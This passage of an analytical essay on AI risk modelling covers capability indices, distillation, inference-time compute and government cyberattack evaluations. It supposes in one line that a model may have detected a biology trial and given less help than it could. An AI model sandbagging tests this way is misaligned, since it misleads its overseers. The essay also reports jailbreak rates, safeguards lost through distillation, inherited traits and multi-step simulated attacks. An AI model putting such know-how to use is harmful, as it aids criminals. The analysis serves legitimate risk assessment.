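The student is far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics but behind it on games and mixed tasks. An analyst would place the student's C well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's if they used only the mathematics test, but below it if they used BALROG. Epoch AI gives no ECI value for this student. The order isn't stable even on a single test, since DeepSeek's own measurements put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead on GPQA Diamond, at 65.0% to the student's 62.1%.

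This is a problem for measured capability too, which assumes that equal scores mean equal risk. If students do better on popular benchmarks than on other tasks, a student at C = 145 is less likely to succeed at an unfamiliar harmful task than an ordinary model with the same score. Breaking into a network, for example, takes many steps in an environment that reacts, so it is more like a game than an exam question.

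Memorised test questions could also inflate a student's scores, whether they were in its own training data or its teacher's. DeepSeek removed training texts that overlapped with test questions, but says paraphrases could have slipped through. R1, the teacher, solved 75% of the 2025 AIME problems, which appeared after its training, compared with 79.8% for 2024. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of R1's score, or by extension what its students learned from it, and uneven skills seem the more serious concern.

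The benchmark error would have to be very large for compute to be the better index. If benchmarks overstated the capability of the student in the running example by 5 points, its true capability would be 140 and its success probability 0.3%. The prediction from the measured score would overstate that probability by a factor of 2.7, while the prediction from the student's own compute would still understate it by a factor of seven. An analyst can also reduce the benchmark error by choosing tests that resemble the harmful task, but the choice of tests doesn't change the prediction from compute.

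None of these experiments measured whether hazardous capability passes from teacher to student. The way distillation works suggests the answer depends on the hazard. Finding flaws in software draws on general programming skill, which DeepSeek's students clearly acquired. A skill that requires specialised facts, such as how to grow a particular pathogen, would transfer only if the teacher's answers contained those facts, and a teacher that refuses such requests will provide few of those facts. A student can still learn the missing facts from other text, and better reasoning may help it use them.

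A student model does not inherit safeguards that sit outside its teacher's weights. DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and found that 4.3% of responses were unsafe with the company's filtering system in place and 85.9% without it. A student trained on R1's answers has no such filter unless whoever runs it adds one. Two models with the same C can therefore give a criminal very different amounts of help, so a risk model needs a separate parameter for safeguards.

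### Whether propensities pass on too

A student may also pick up its teacher's habits, including some that don't appear in the training text. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, naming cats as its favourite animal and working them into its replies.

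Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small Gemma model. The effect did not appear in the original experiments when teacher and student came from different base models, so it is more of a concern for a company that trains successive models from one base than for a developer that copies a rival's model.

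*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is correct, the effect may not appear when a developer updates all the weights. It would still matter for open-weight models, because people with modest hardware often use LoRA to fine-tune them. The explanation is harder to apply to the GPT models, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

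A preference for cats is harmless, but a tendency to deceive users or ignore instructions could spread in the same way. Neither index would reflect it, because the student's training compute and test scores would be the same whether or not the teacher had the trait. To estimate a student's propensity for such behavior, an analyst would need to test for it directly, and would benefit from knowing which teacher the student had and how that teacher behaved.

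### The lag of open-weight models

Distillation also affects how soon a capability spreads beyond the companies that first develop it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the lag on cyber tasks was four to seven months.

In the same year, developers of closed models claimed that competitors had copied their models' outputs on a large scale. These developers have a commercial interest in restricting their rivals, and they hold most of the usage records that could confirm the claims. The claims are plausible in that copying doesn't require much data. DeepSeek changed its student models' abilities with about 800,000 examples. But evidence that a competitor collected outputs would not show how much of its model's capability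 came from them.

Distillation can explain only part of such a short lag, and R1 is the best evidence of this. DeepSeek trained an earlier version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct final answers and giving it no worked examples to imitate. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the 79.2% of OpenAI's o1, which had come out the month before R1. The base model's training data may have included other models' answers from the web, but the gain during reinforcement learning came from the model's own attempts. DeepSeek estimated that training R1-Zero and R1 from the base model cost $294,000 in total, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

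A student also needs a capable base model, which somebody has to train at full cost, and it can't learn from a teacher until that teacher is available. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* calls distillation economical and effective but adds that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Developers of open models do both, and they use the same published research as everyone else.

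A lag in months can be converted into a risk parameter. The results of Ho and colleagues imply that leading models gain about 13 ECI points a year, so a four-month lag corresponds to about 4 points and a seven-month lag to about 8. If the best closed model in the running example has a success probability of 2%, the best open-weight model's is 0.8% with a four-month lag or 0.4% with a seven-month lag. The open-weight figures would be even lower if many of these models are distilled from stronger ones and their benchmark scores overstate their capability. But a lower success probability per attempt does not necessarily mean less harm, because nobody can withdraw the weights or block a user, and the number of attempts may rise.

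## Inference-time compute: capability bought after training

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but its capability also depends on how much compute people use to run it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, gained much of its strength by using compute to search through possible moves during play. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, puts the finished program at about 5,185 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results against one another. Without search, the same weights had a rating of 3,055, around the level of a professional. The best human players are in the low 3,000s.

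### Longer reasoning, more attempts and longer runs

Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so inference compute rises with the number of tokens the model reads and writes. One way to use more is to let the model reason for longer before it answers, so that it can break a problem into parts, correct mistakes and try other approaches. Another is to generate many separate answers and select one, either by checking each or by taking the most common. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls these sequential and parallel scaling, and also describes hybrids that branch from partial solutions.

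A user can also give the model tools and let it work as an agent for hours. The agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. A long run can produce more text than the model can take in at once, so the software running the agent replaces the older text with a summary.

None of this changes the weights, and the compute is tiny compared with training. A run of 50 million tokens on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of that model's training compute. Adding the run to F would not visibly change a compute index.

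Extra tokens help only if the model can use them well. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, notes that until recently many agents soon stopped improving because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from failures. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make long reasoning more productive by strengthening habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. OpenAI showed in 2024 that its reasoning model o1 improved on a hard mathematics test both with more of this training and with more time to think.

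The training can take little compute relative to its effect. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reports that on three tests of science and mathematics, reasoning models did as well as other models trained with ten times the compute. At that time, later training stages typically added about 1% to a model's training compute. In the running example, 1% more compute adds 0.04 points of predicted capability, while a gain equivalent to ten times the compute adds 10 points. Some developers have since used far more compute for these later stages. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training to develop Grok 4, without an obvious jump in performance.

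### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the running example p is 2%, so 50 attempts give

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Ten attempts would give 18%, and 150 would give 95%.

Attempts by one model on one target are rarely independent, because the reason the first attempt failed is likely to make the next one fail too. Suppose the 2% is an average over targets, and the model succeeds 20% of the time against one target in ten and never against the rest. Fifty attempts on a single target then have a 10% chance of at least one success, instead of 64%, because the target must be one of the vulnerable ones. An attacker who makes one attempt on each of 50 different targets still has a 64% chance of at least one success.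 Repetition therefore helps a criminal who will rob anyone more than a spy who wants a particular company's files.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, gave models far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. On FrontierMath, a single attempt solved an average of 62.5% of the problems with 10 million tokens and about 51% with 1 million. Ten independent attempts, each with a 51% chance of success, would almost always include a success, but ten attempts of 1 million tokens each solved only 65.3% of the problems because the models kept failing the same ones. The sample had just 12 problems, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall.

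The user also has to recognise a success. Someone who breaks into a computer knows it at once, but someone with 50 AI-written laboratory protocols may have no way to tell which one works. Choosing at random would bring the probability back to 2%. An imperfect check helps less than one might expect. If it passes every working attempt and also 10% of the failures, the first attempt to pass is a real success with probability

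0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

More attempts can't raise this figure. Only a better check can.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of such a check by letting models submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. Even the smaller figure is generous, because they counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, whether or not the model knew which one. When they scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test on which models kept a correct answer once they found it.

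Repeated attempts also make it easy to count the same risk twice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), like Murray and colleagues, multiplies the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success. An analyst can treat 50 automated tries as 50 attempts at 2% each, or as one attempt at up to 64%. Raising both the number of attempts and the probability of success to account for the same tries would exaggerate the risk.

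### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Training and inference compute both improve performance, so a developer can partly substitute one for the other. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could reduce training compute by about a factor of ten. Snell and colleagues argued in 2024 that using inference compute well can be more effective than adding parameters. Both studies predate most of today's reasoning models and long-running agents.

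The exchange rate adds a term to the equation for capability:

C(B) = α + β log10 F + γt + u + δ log10(B/B₀)

B is the inference budget, B₀ is a reference budget, and δ is the number of points that a tenfold larger budget adds. In the running example, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. If matching that gain takes 10 to 100 times the inference compute, δ is between 5 and 10. A tenfold budget then raises the success probability from 2% to between 5% and 13%, and a hundredfold budget raises it to between 13% and 53%, if the gains continue that far.

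Some theory supports the logarithmic form. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues model reasoning as a partly random walk through a network of learned skills, and derive that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. They argue that developers should plan training and inference as a single budget, because better training makes each reasoning step more effective.

Ruiloba Portilla re-estimated the exchange rate between training and inference compute from public results for recent models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million output tokens over the test, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. The essay gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both factors fall within the range from 2023. The increase in inference compute would probably be smaller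 if measured in FLOP, because models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use fewer operations per token.

How much training compute extra inference can replace depends on the task. The same essay compares two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one. The larger model generally gained more on harder tests, so for the tasks that matter most for risk, extra inference may be a poor substitute for training compute.

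Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns to using more tokens in every half-year period, although the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew. This is weaker evidence for a limit than it appears, because most of the data compare different models, and those that use very many tokens without scoring higher may simply be worse models. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts. Researchers have to vary the budget for the same model to measure the effect of increasing it.

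### AISI's simulated network attacks

AISI has done this with computer attacks. In its simulation The Last Ones (Folkerts et al., 2026), an agent gets access to a small corporate network and must steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which include mapping the network, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent has standard attack tools and can use up to 100 million tokens.

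In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this new Anthropic model completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of its ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With samples this small, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%.

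AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded a success rate of zero for models that completed the attack in 30% to 60% of longer runs. Even 100 million tokens may be too few, since three of the five models whose results McFadyen and colleagues analysed were still improving at that limit. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 after little progress and the newer Mythos Preview near the top.

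AISI also uses shorter tasks, in which the agent must exploit a weakness in one system to find a hidden piece of text. With the security company Irregular, AISI tested models released up to November 2025 and found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

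The effect is easier to compare with other measures when it is expressed as a time horizon. AISI calculates time horizons at a success rate of 80%, while METR uses 50%. For the best models, AISI estimates a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The longer estimate is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. At Epoch AI's rough rate of 5 ECI points per doubling of METR's time horizon, a sevenfold increase corresponds to 14 points, which would raise the success probability in the running example from 2% to 25%.

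Long tasks need large token budgets because they take many steps. Across AISI's tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew with human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most in a risk model.

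These simulations are easier than real attacks because they have no active defenders and, as AISI notes, the agent isn't penalized for setting off security alerts. On a defended network, longer runs and repeated attempts would give defenders more chances to notice the attack, so a larger budget would probably help less.

The effect also varies between fields. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token budget from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions. Going beyond the usual budgets also added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but those budgets already reach about 16 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, inference compute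 should increase the risk of cyberattacks more than the risk of biological misuse, where testing an idea may take days in a laboratory.

### A curve instead of a score

Training compute does not reflect any of these gains, because F is the same for every budget. An analyst could add the term δ log10(B/B₀) to a compute index, but δ differs between models and tasks, and estimating it requires tests.

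A capability score includes the gains from inference-time compute only up to the budget the evaluator allowed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another benchmark of simulated attacks, allows 150 steps for breaking into a web application, 500 for moving through an internal network, and two hours for either. Its success rates are therefore a lower bound on what the same agents could do for an attacker with more time.

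The choice of token budget can determine a risk model's result. Anterola and colleagues treat The Last Ones as the best public indicator of autonomous attack capability, but warn that it doesn't directly estimate how often real attacks succeed. An analyst who used its completion rates as success probabilities anyway would enter zero for a budget of 10 million tokens and 30% to 60% for the best models at 100 million.

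The simplest remedy is to test every model at the same stated compute budget. If real attackers use more compute than the evaluators, the predictions are still sound as long as every model gains equally from it, because the curve was fitted to scores with the same error. But newer models tend to gain more. Suppose an attacker's larger budget would add 5 points to the scores of the models used to fit the curve and 12 points to a new model's score. The new model's measured score is then 7 points too low relative to the curve, so the analyst predicts 2% when the true probability is about 8%.

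AISI's trend estimates show the same problem. In February 2026, AISI estimated that models' time horizon on cyber tasks, measured with 2.5 million tokens per task, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, AISI finds that the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. AISI still uses the smaller budget for its regular comparisons because, with the larger one, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The smaller budget is sensible for comparing models over time, but a risk estimate based on it would be too low.

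A better index is the whole curve C(B), read at the budget a given kind of attacker could afford. The low end of the curve matters for a criminal with a few hundred dollars, and the high end matters for a government. McFadyen and colleagues likewise recommend reporting results over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. The curve also depends on how a user divides the budget. Ten short attempts beat one long attempt on Humanity's Last Exam, by 61% to 42%, but some of the newest models did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt.

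Testing at large budgets is expensive, since each task needs several runs. AISI is trying to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs, and to find the budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. If the forecasts work, evaluators could estimate most of the curve without running the most expensive tests.

### Ord's argument and the cost of inference

Ord argues that inference scaling weakens rules based on training compute, because a model below a threshold could perform like one above it. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27. In the running example, this improvement would raise the model's success probability from 0.04% to 13%.

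Ruiloba Portilla replies that returns diminish and that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget, so training compute still limits what a model can do. The two nearly agree on the exchange rate between training and inference compute. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each tenfold saving in training compute, a thousandfold saving would require about 16,000 times the inference compute, close to Ord's 10,000. They disagree about whether gains continue over that range. Ord accepts that gains from current methods often level off, but expects developers to keep raising the amount of compute at which this happens. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

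Ord would keep compute thresholds because the largest models also benefit from extra inference, and he expects the most capable systems to keep using a lot of training compute. He suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models given extra training for long reasoning, or relying more on capability tests with large inference budgets. Only the tests would help a risk model, because a second threshold still doesn't provide a probability.

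Expensive inference limits who can use it, an objection to Ord's argument that his own report develops. If a model needs 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Stealing a model's weights also becomes less attractive when the model is expensive to run. The first version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), predicted that open-weight models would become less important for the same reason, while the later report says "somewhat" less important. Ord makes an exception for attackers who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information needed for a biological weapon, because they could afford a much higher cost per task than a business could.

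Cost is not a real obstacle at the budgets AISI used for its shorter tasks. According to AISI, runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $500 on average. But Ord's factor of 10,000 would raise the cost of a $10 run to $100,000. Most criminals couldn't pay that for a single attempt, but a government could.

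That barrier may not last. Ruiloba Portilla reports an Epoch AI estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. At the median rate, a $100,000 attempt would cost $2,000 after one year and $40 after two. At the slowest rate, it would cost about $1,200 after two years. Ruiloba Portilla's own estimate, based on the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is a median factor of 73 a year. The weighted average is 32,000, but leaving out the trend line that starts from the unusually expensive o1 lowers it to 27, so the median is more credible.

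These price estimates include the effect of better and smaller models, part of which the equation already includes in γt. To avoid counting that part twice, an analyst who gives an attacker next year's more efficient model should increase the attacker's token budget only as fast as the price per token falls for a model of the same size, rather than by a factor of 50. That price probably falls much more slowly than these estimates suggest.

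A developer can also reduce the cost by training a new model to directly give the answers that the old model reached only after long reasoning, and then repeating the process. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, by learning to predict the moves its own search found. Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet been seen to do this successfully with language models, and warned that the method might soon stop working. Ruiloba Portilla finds conditions favourable, with smaller models and falling costs, but no direct evidence that developers have completed this cycle. If they do, successor models will need far fewer tokens to do some of what now requires 100 million.

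## Whether capability predicts hazard and misbehaviour

Larger token budgets and better harnesses improve an analyst's estimate of a model's capability, C. But the arguments for both indices also depend on C predicting the risk parameter. In the equation logit p = a + bC, the analyst has to find a and b for each harmful task, and can't get either from a benchmark score. Researchers have so far relied mainly on experts' judgement to estimate them for success probabilities. It isn't clear that b is positive for propensities.

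### What experts infer from a benchmark

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to link benchmark results to risk for a single step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group has used targeted phishing emails to get into a large company's systems and now needs working malware. Cybersecurity experts estimated how likely the group was to develop and deploy it with unrestricted access to a language model. Professional forecasters in another study had put the probability without AI at 25%.

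The experts based their estimates on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. Each puzzle has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team needed. The researchers chose five puzzles and asked the experts to suppose that each in turn was the hardest one the model could solve. The researchers followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). In this protocol, experts make an estimate alone, discuss it with a group and revise it, and the researchers combine the revised estimates mathematically instead of pressing the group to agree.

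The researchers invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop. Those who took part worked in two groups, and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two of the seven who had misunderstood the question, and the table averages the revised estimates of the other five.

| First solve time of the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
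|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Group A's estimates rise by 1.9 in log-odds from the easiest puzzle to the hardest, about three times as much as Group B's, which rise by 0.6. Both groups had the same information about the model. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought the puzzles were too isolated and tidy to provide much evidence about real malware development, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

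This disagreement is about the world the model would operate in, so testing the model on more puzzles wouldn't settle it. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter, rather than from having too few. They recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

Members of a group influenced one another, so the workshop probably produced closer to two independent opinions than five. One expert in Group A raised an estimate for the fourth puzzle from 40% to 55% after talking with two colleagues, who both settled on 60%. Some participants also noticed that taking the puzzles in order of difficulty tempted them to raise their estimate each time.

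The disagreement matters more now that models have improved. Anterola and colleagues report a top Cybench score of about 93%, which is close to saturation. The best current models are therefore at the far end of the curve, where the two groups differ by 34 percentage points, and Cybench can't distinguish them from even stronger models.

The 25% baseline also reveals a gap in the equation for p, which lets the success probability fall towards zero as C falls. Criminals who succeed a quarter of the time without AI will still do so if they have a useless model. For this kind of misuse, a better form is

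p = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × q, with logit q = a + bC

Here p₀ is the success probability without AI, and q is the share of failures that the model turns into successes. With p₀ at 25%, the two groups' estimates for the hardest puzzle imply q values of 62% and 17%. The simpler equation works when a model acts alone or when people would almost never succeed without it.

### From one step to a whole attack

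*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Nine human experts gave estimates for one of these, ransomware attacks on small companies. The scenario has ten parameters and five levels of difficulty, so a full set is 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a confidence level. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

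Without AI, the ransomware scenario has 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attacks a year. An attack succeeds 6.4% of the time and costs the victim about $0.8 million, which comes to

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

AI can change all four terms, and the human experts agreed most closely on the success probability. They differed much more about the number of groups, the number of attacks and the damage, and their disagreement about these three grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates.

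An index that predicts success probabilities well may therefore predict harm badly. If an analyst underestimates each of the four terms by a factor of two, the estimate of total harm is too low by a factor of 16.

The simulated experts also gave some implausible answers. They sometimes estimated that a model would help criminals less if it could solve a harder task, even though they had been told that it could solve the easier ones too. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the calculated risk was lower with the AI of 2025 than with no AI at all. The researchers attribute this partly to rationales that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the simulated experts' narrow ranges, which left out the high values that had raised the baseline average. The human experts had lapses too. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same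 value at every level of difficulty.

Some benchmarks are only weakly related to the parameters estimated from them. The researchers used Cybench to estimate success in ransom negotiations, for example, while acknowledging that neither of their two benchmarks suited the purpose. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and publish them so that other experts can say where they disagree.

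### A cyber model in dollars

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, contains a similar model that uses test results directly as success probabilities. The model starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this sum among ten types of attack, choosing the number of attempts, success rate and damage for each so that the losses add up to the total. They then estimate the additional harm if anyone could use a model like Claude Mythos Preview through a public interface.

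For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and a further 10% with it. Each success costs $4 million. They take the success probability from AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, which the newer version of Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs:

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The ten types of attack total $67.9 billion. The simulated network affects only two of them, ransomware and data theft at large companies. The table shows how the total depends on the success probability for these two.

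| Success probability for attacks on large companies | Basis | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Mythos Preview in The Last Ones | $67.9 billion |
| 20% | GPT-5.5 in the same test, from OpenAI's system card | $55.9 billion |
| 8.4% | Product of estimates for each phase of an attack | $52.4 billion |
| 0% | No completed runs | $49.9 billion |

Raising the success probability from 20% to 60% increases the total by only 21%. Most of the harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes, whose success rates Anterola and colleagues chose themselves. The only capability they measured therefore has a fairly small effect on the total, and an analyst who knew a new model's exact position on a cyber index would still know little about the harm it would cause.

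The 8.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities of each phase of an attack, most of them from the ransomware scenario of Murray, Quarks and colleagues. Anterola and colleagues present it as another estimate of the quantity they put at 60%, and leave the sevenfold difference as an open question. The difference may partly arise because the 60% comes from a simulated network that nobody was defending.

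Access to the model matters more than any of these choices. Anterola and colleagues estimate the additional harm at $135.8 billion if the developer releases the weights, but only $0.32 billion if it restricts access to vetted customers. They cite no source for the multipliers behind these figures. They call all their parameter values illustrative and claim with confidence only that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. That claim still holds if defenders' own use of AI cancels all the additional harm from common crimes, because the attacks on large companies would still cost about $18 billion. But most of that $18 billion depends on the 60%. With 8.4%, it falls to about $2.8 billion, and a baseline at the low end of the interval would bring it below $1 billion.

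### Tests within one field can disagree

A test that resembles the harmful task should need less interpretation than a general index, but even within cybersecurity, the measured difference between two models depends heavily on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on FrontierCyber, where models must attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. The table adds the ExploitGym scores that Simon Willison compared and shows what each result would imply in the running example if Sol's success probability were 2%.

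| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds | Implied p for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 0.5 | 3% |
| FrontierCyber, medium tasks | 15% | 30% | 0.9 | 5% |
| FrontierCyber, easy tasks | 14% | 63% | 2.3 | 18% |

A fourth test gives an even larger difference. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. The model starts without login details and must take control of the company's research systems. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Sol never succeeded. Eleven successes in 11 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 72%, but the difference from Sol is too large to be chance unless AISI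 ran Sol only once or twice.

Such jumps are easier to understand for long tasks. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, and a single mistake ends it. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99%, the share of runs that complete the attack rises from 0.5% to 61%. The log-odds rise by 2.4 for a single step and by 5.7 for the whole attack. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, which reduces the effect. Still, a slope b estimated from short tasks will probably be too low for a long attack that depends on the same skills.

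Zero Energy also doesn't give a success probability for real attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without breaking in from outside.

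Other differences could make real attacks easier. AISI says that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test is strong evidence that b is positive and large for this kind of attack, but a still depends on how real networks differ from the simulation.

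### Why biology is harder

Some AI models relevant to biological risk are not language models. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and ProteinMPNN proposes sequences that should fold into a given shape. Anterola and colleagues cite Jonas Sandbrink's 2023 distinction between language models, which mainly make information easier to obtain, and biological design tools, which affect the design of the biological agents themselves.

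Design tools can be powerful with little training compute. Executive Order 14110 allowed for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. In the running example, a curve fitted to language models would give a design tool trained on 10^23 FLOP a success probability of 0.005%, which would be meaningless because the slope describes how language models improve with compute. A general capability index has a similar problem, since a model that only outputs protein structures can't take a programming test.

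A language model can also operate such tools. In the Virtual Lab project, AI agents combined several of them to design 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19, and the researchers validated the designs in the laboratory. Neither the compute nor the test scores of any one component would have predicted this capability, because it came from combining the components.

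For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage, given success in the earlier ones. If AI improves only one stage, with initial probability p_i, it can multiply the total by at most 1/p_i. If planning already succeeds 80% of the time, better planning can therefore raise the overall risk by at most a quarter, however capable the model becomes. Physical work and hands-on skill are probably the main obstacles, so they leave more room for an increase, but current tests provide much less information about them.

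Anterola and colleagues add that some stages have alternative routes. If an attacker can try several, and each succeeds independently with probability p_r, the stage succeeds with probability 1 − Π(1 − p_r). A risk model that considers only one route will underestimate the risk. They also cite evidence that laboratory automation and AI assistance are lowering some practical barriers. General capability could therefore have little effect on the total risk while it improves only planning, but a much larger effect once it helps with laboratory work.

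Tests give mixed results. Leading models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, compared with about 22% for human experts. In Anthropic's trials with people, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores for written protocols by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but evaluators judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so the reversal may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected the trial and given less help than it could. An earlier experiment by the research organisation RAND, using models from 2024 or before, found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

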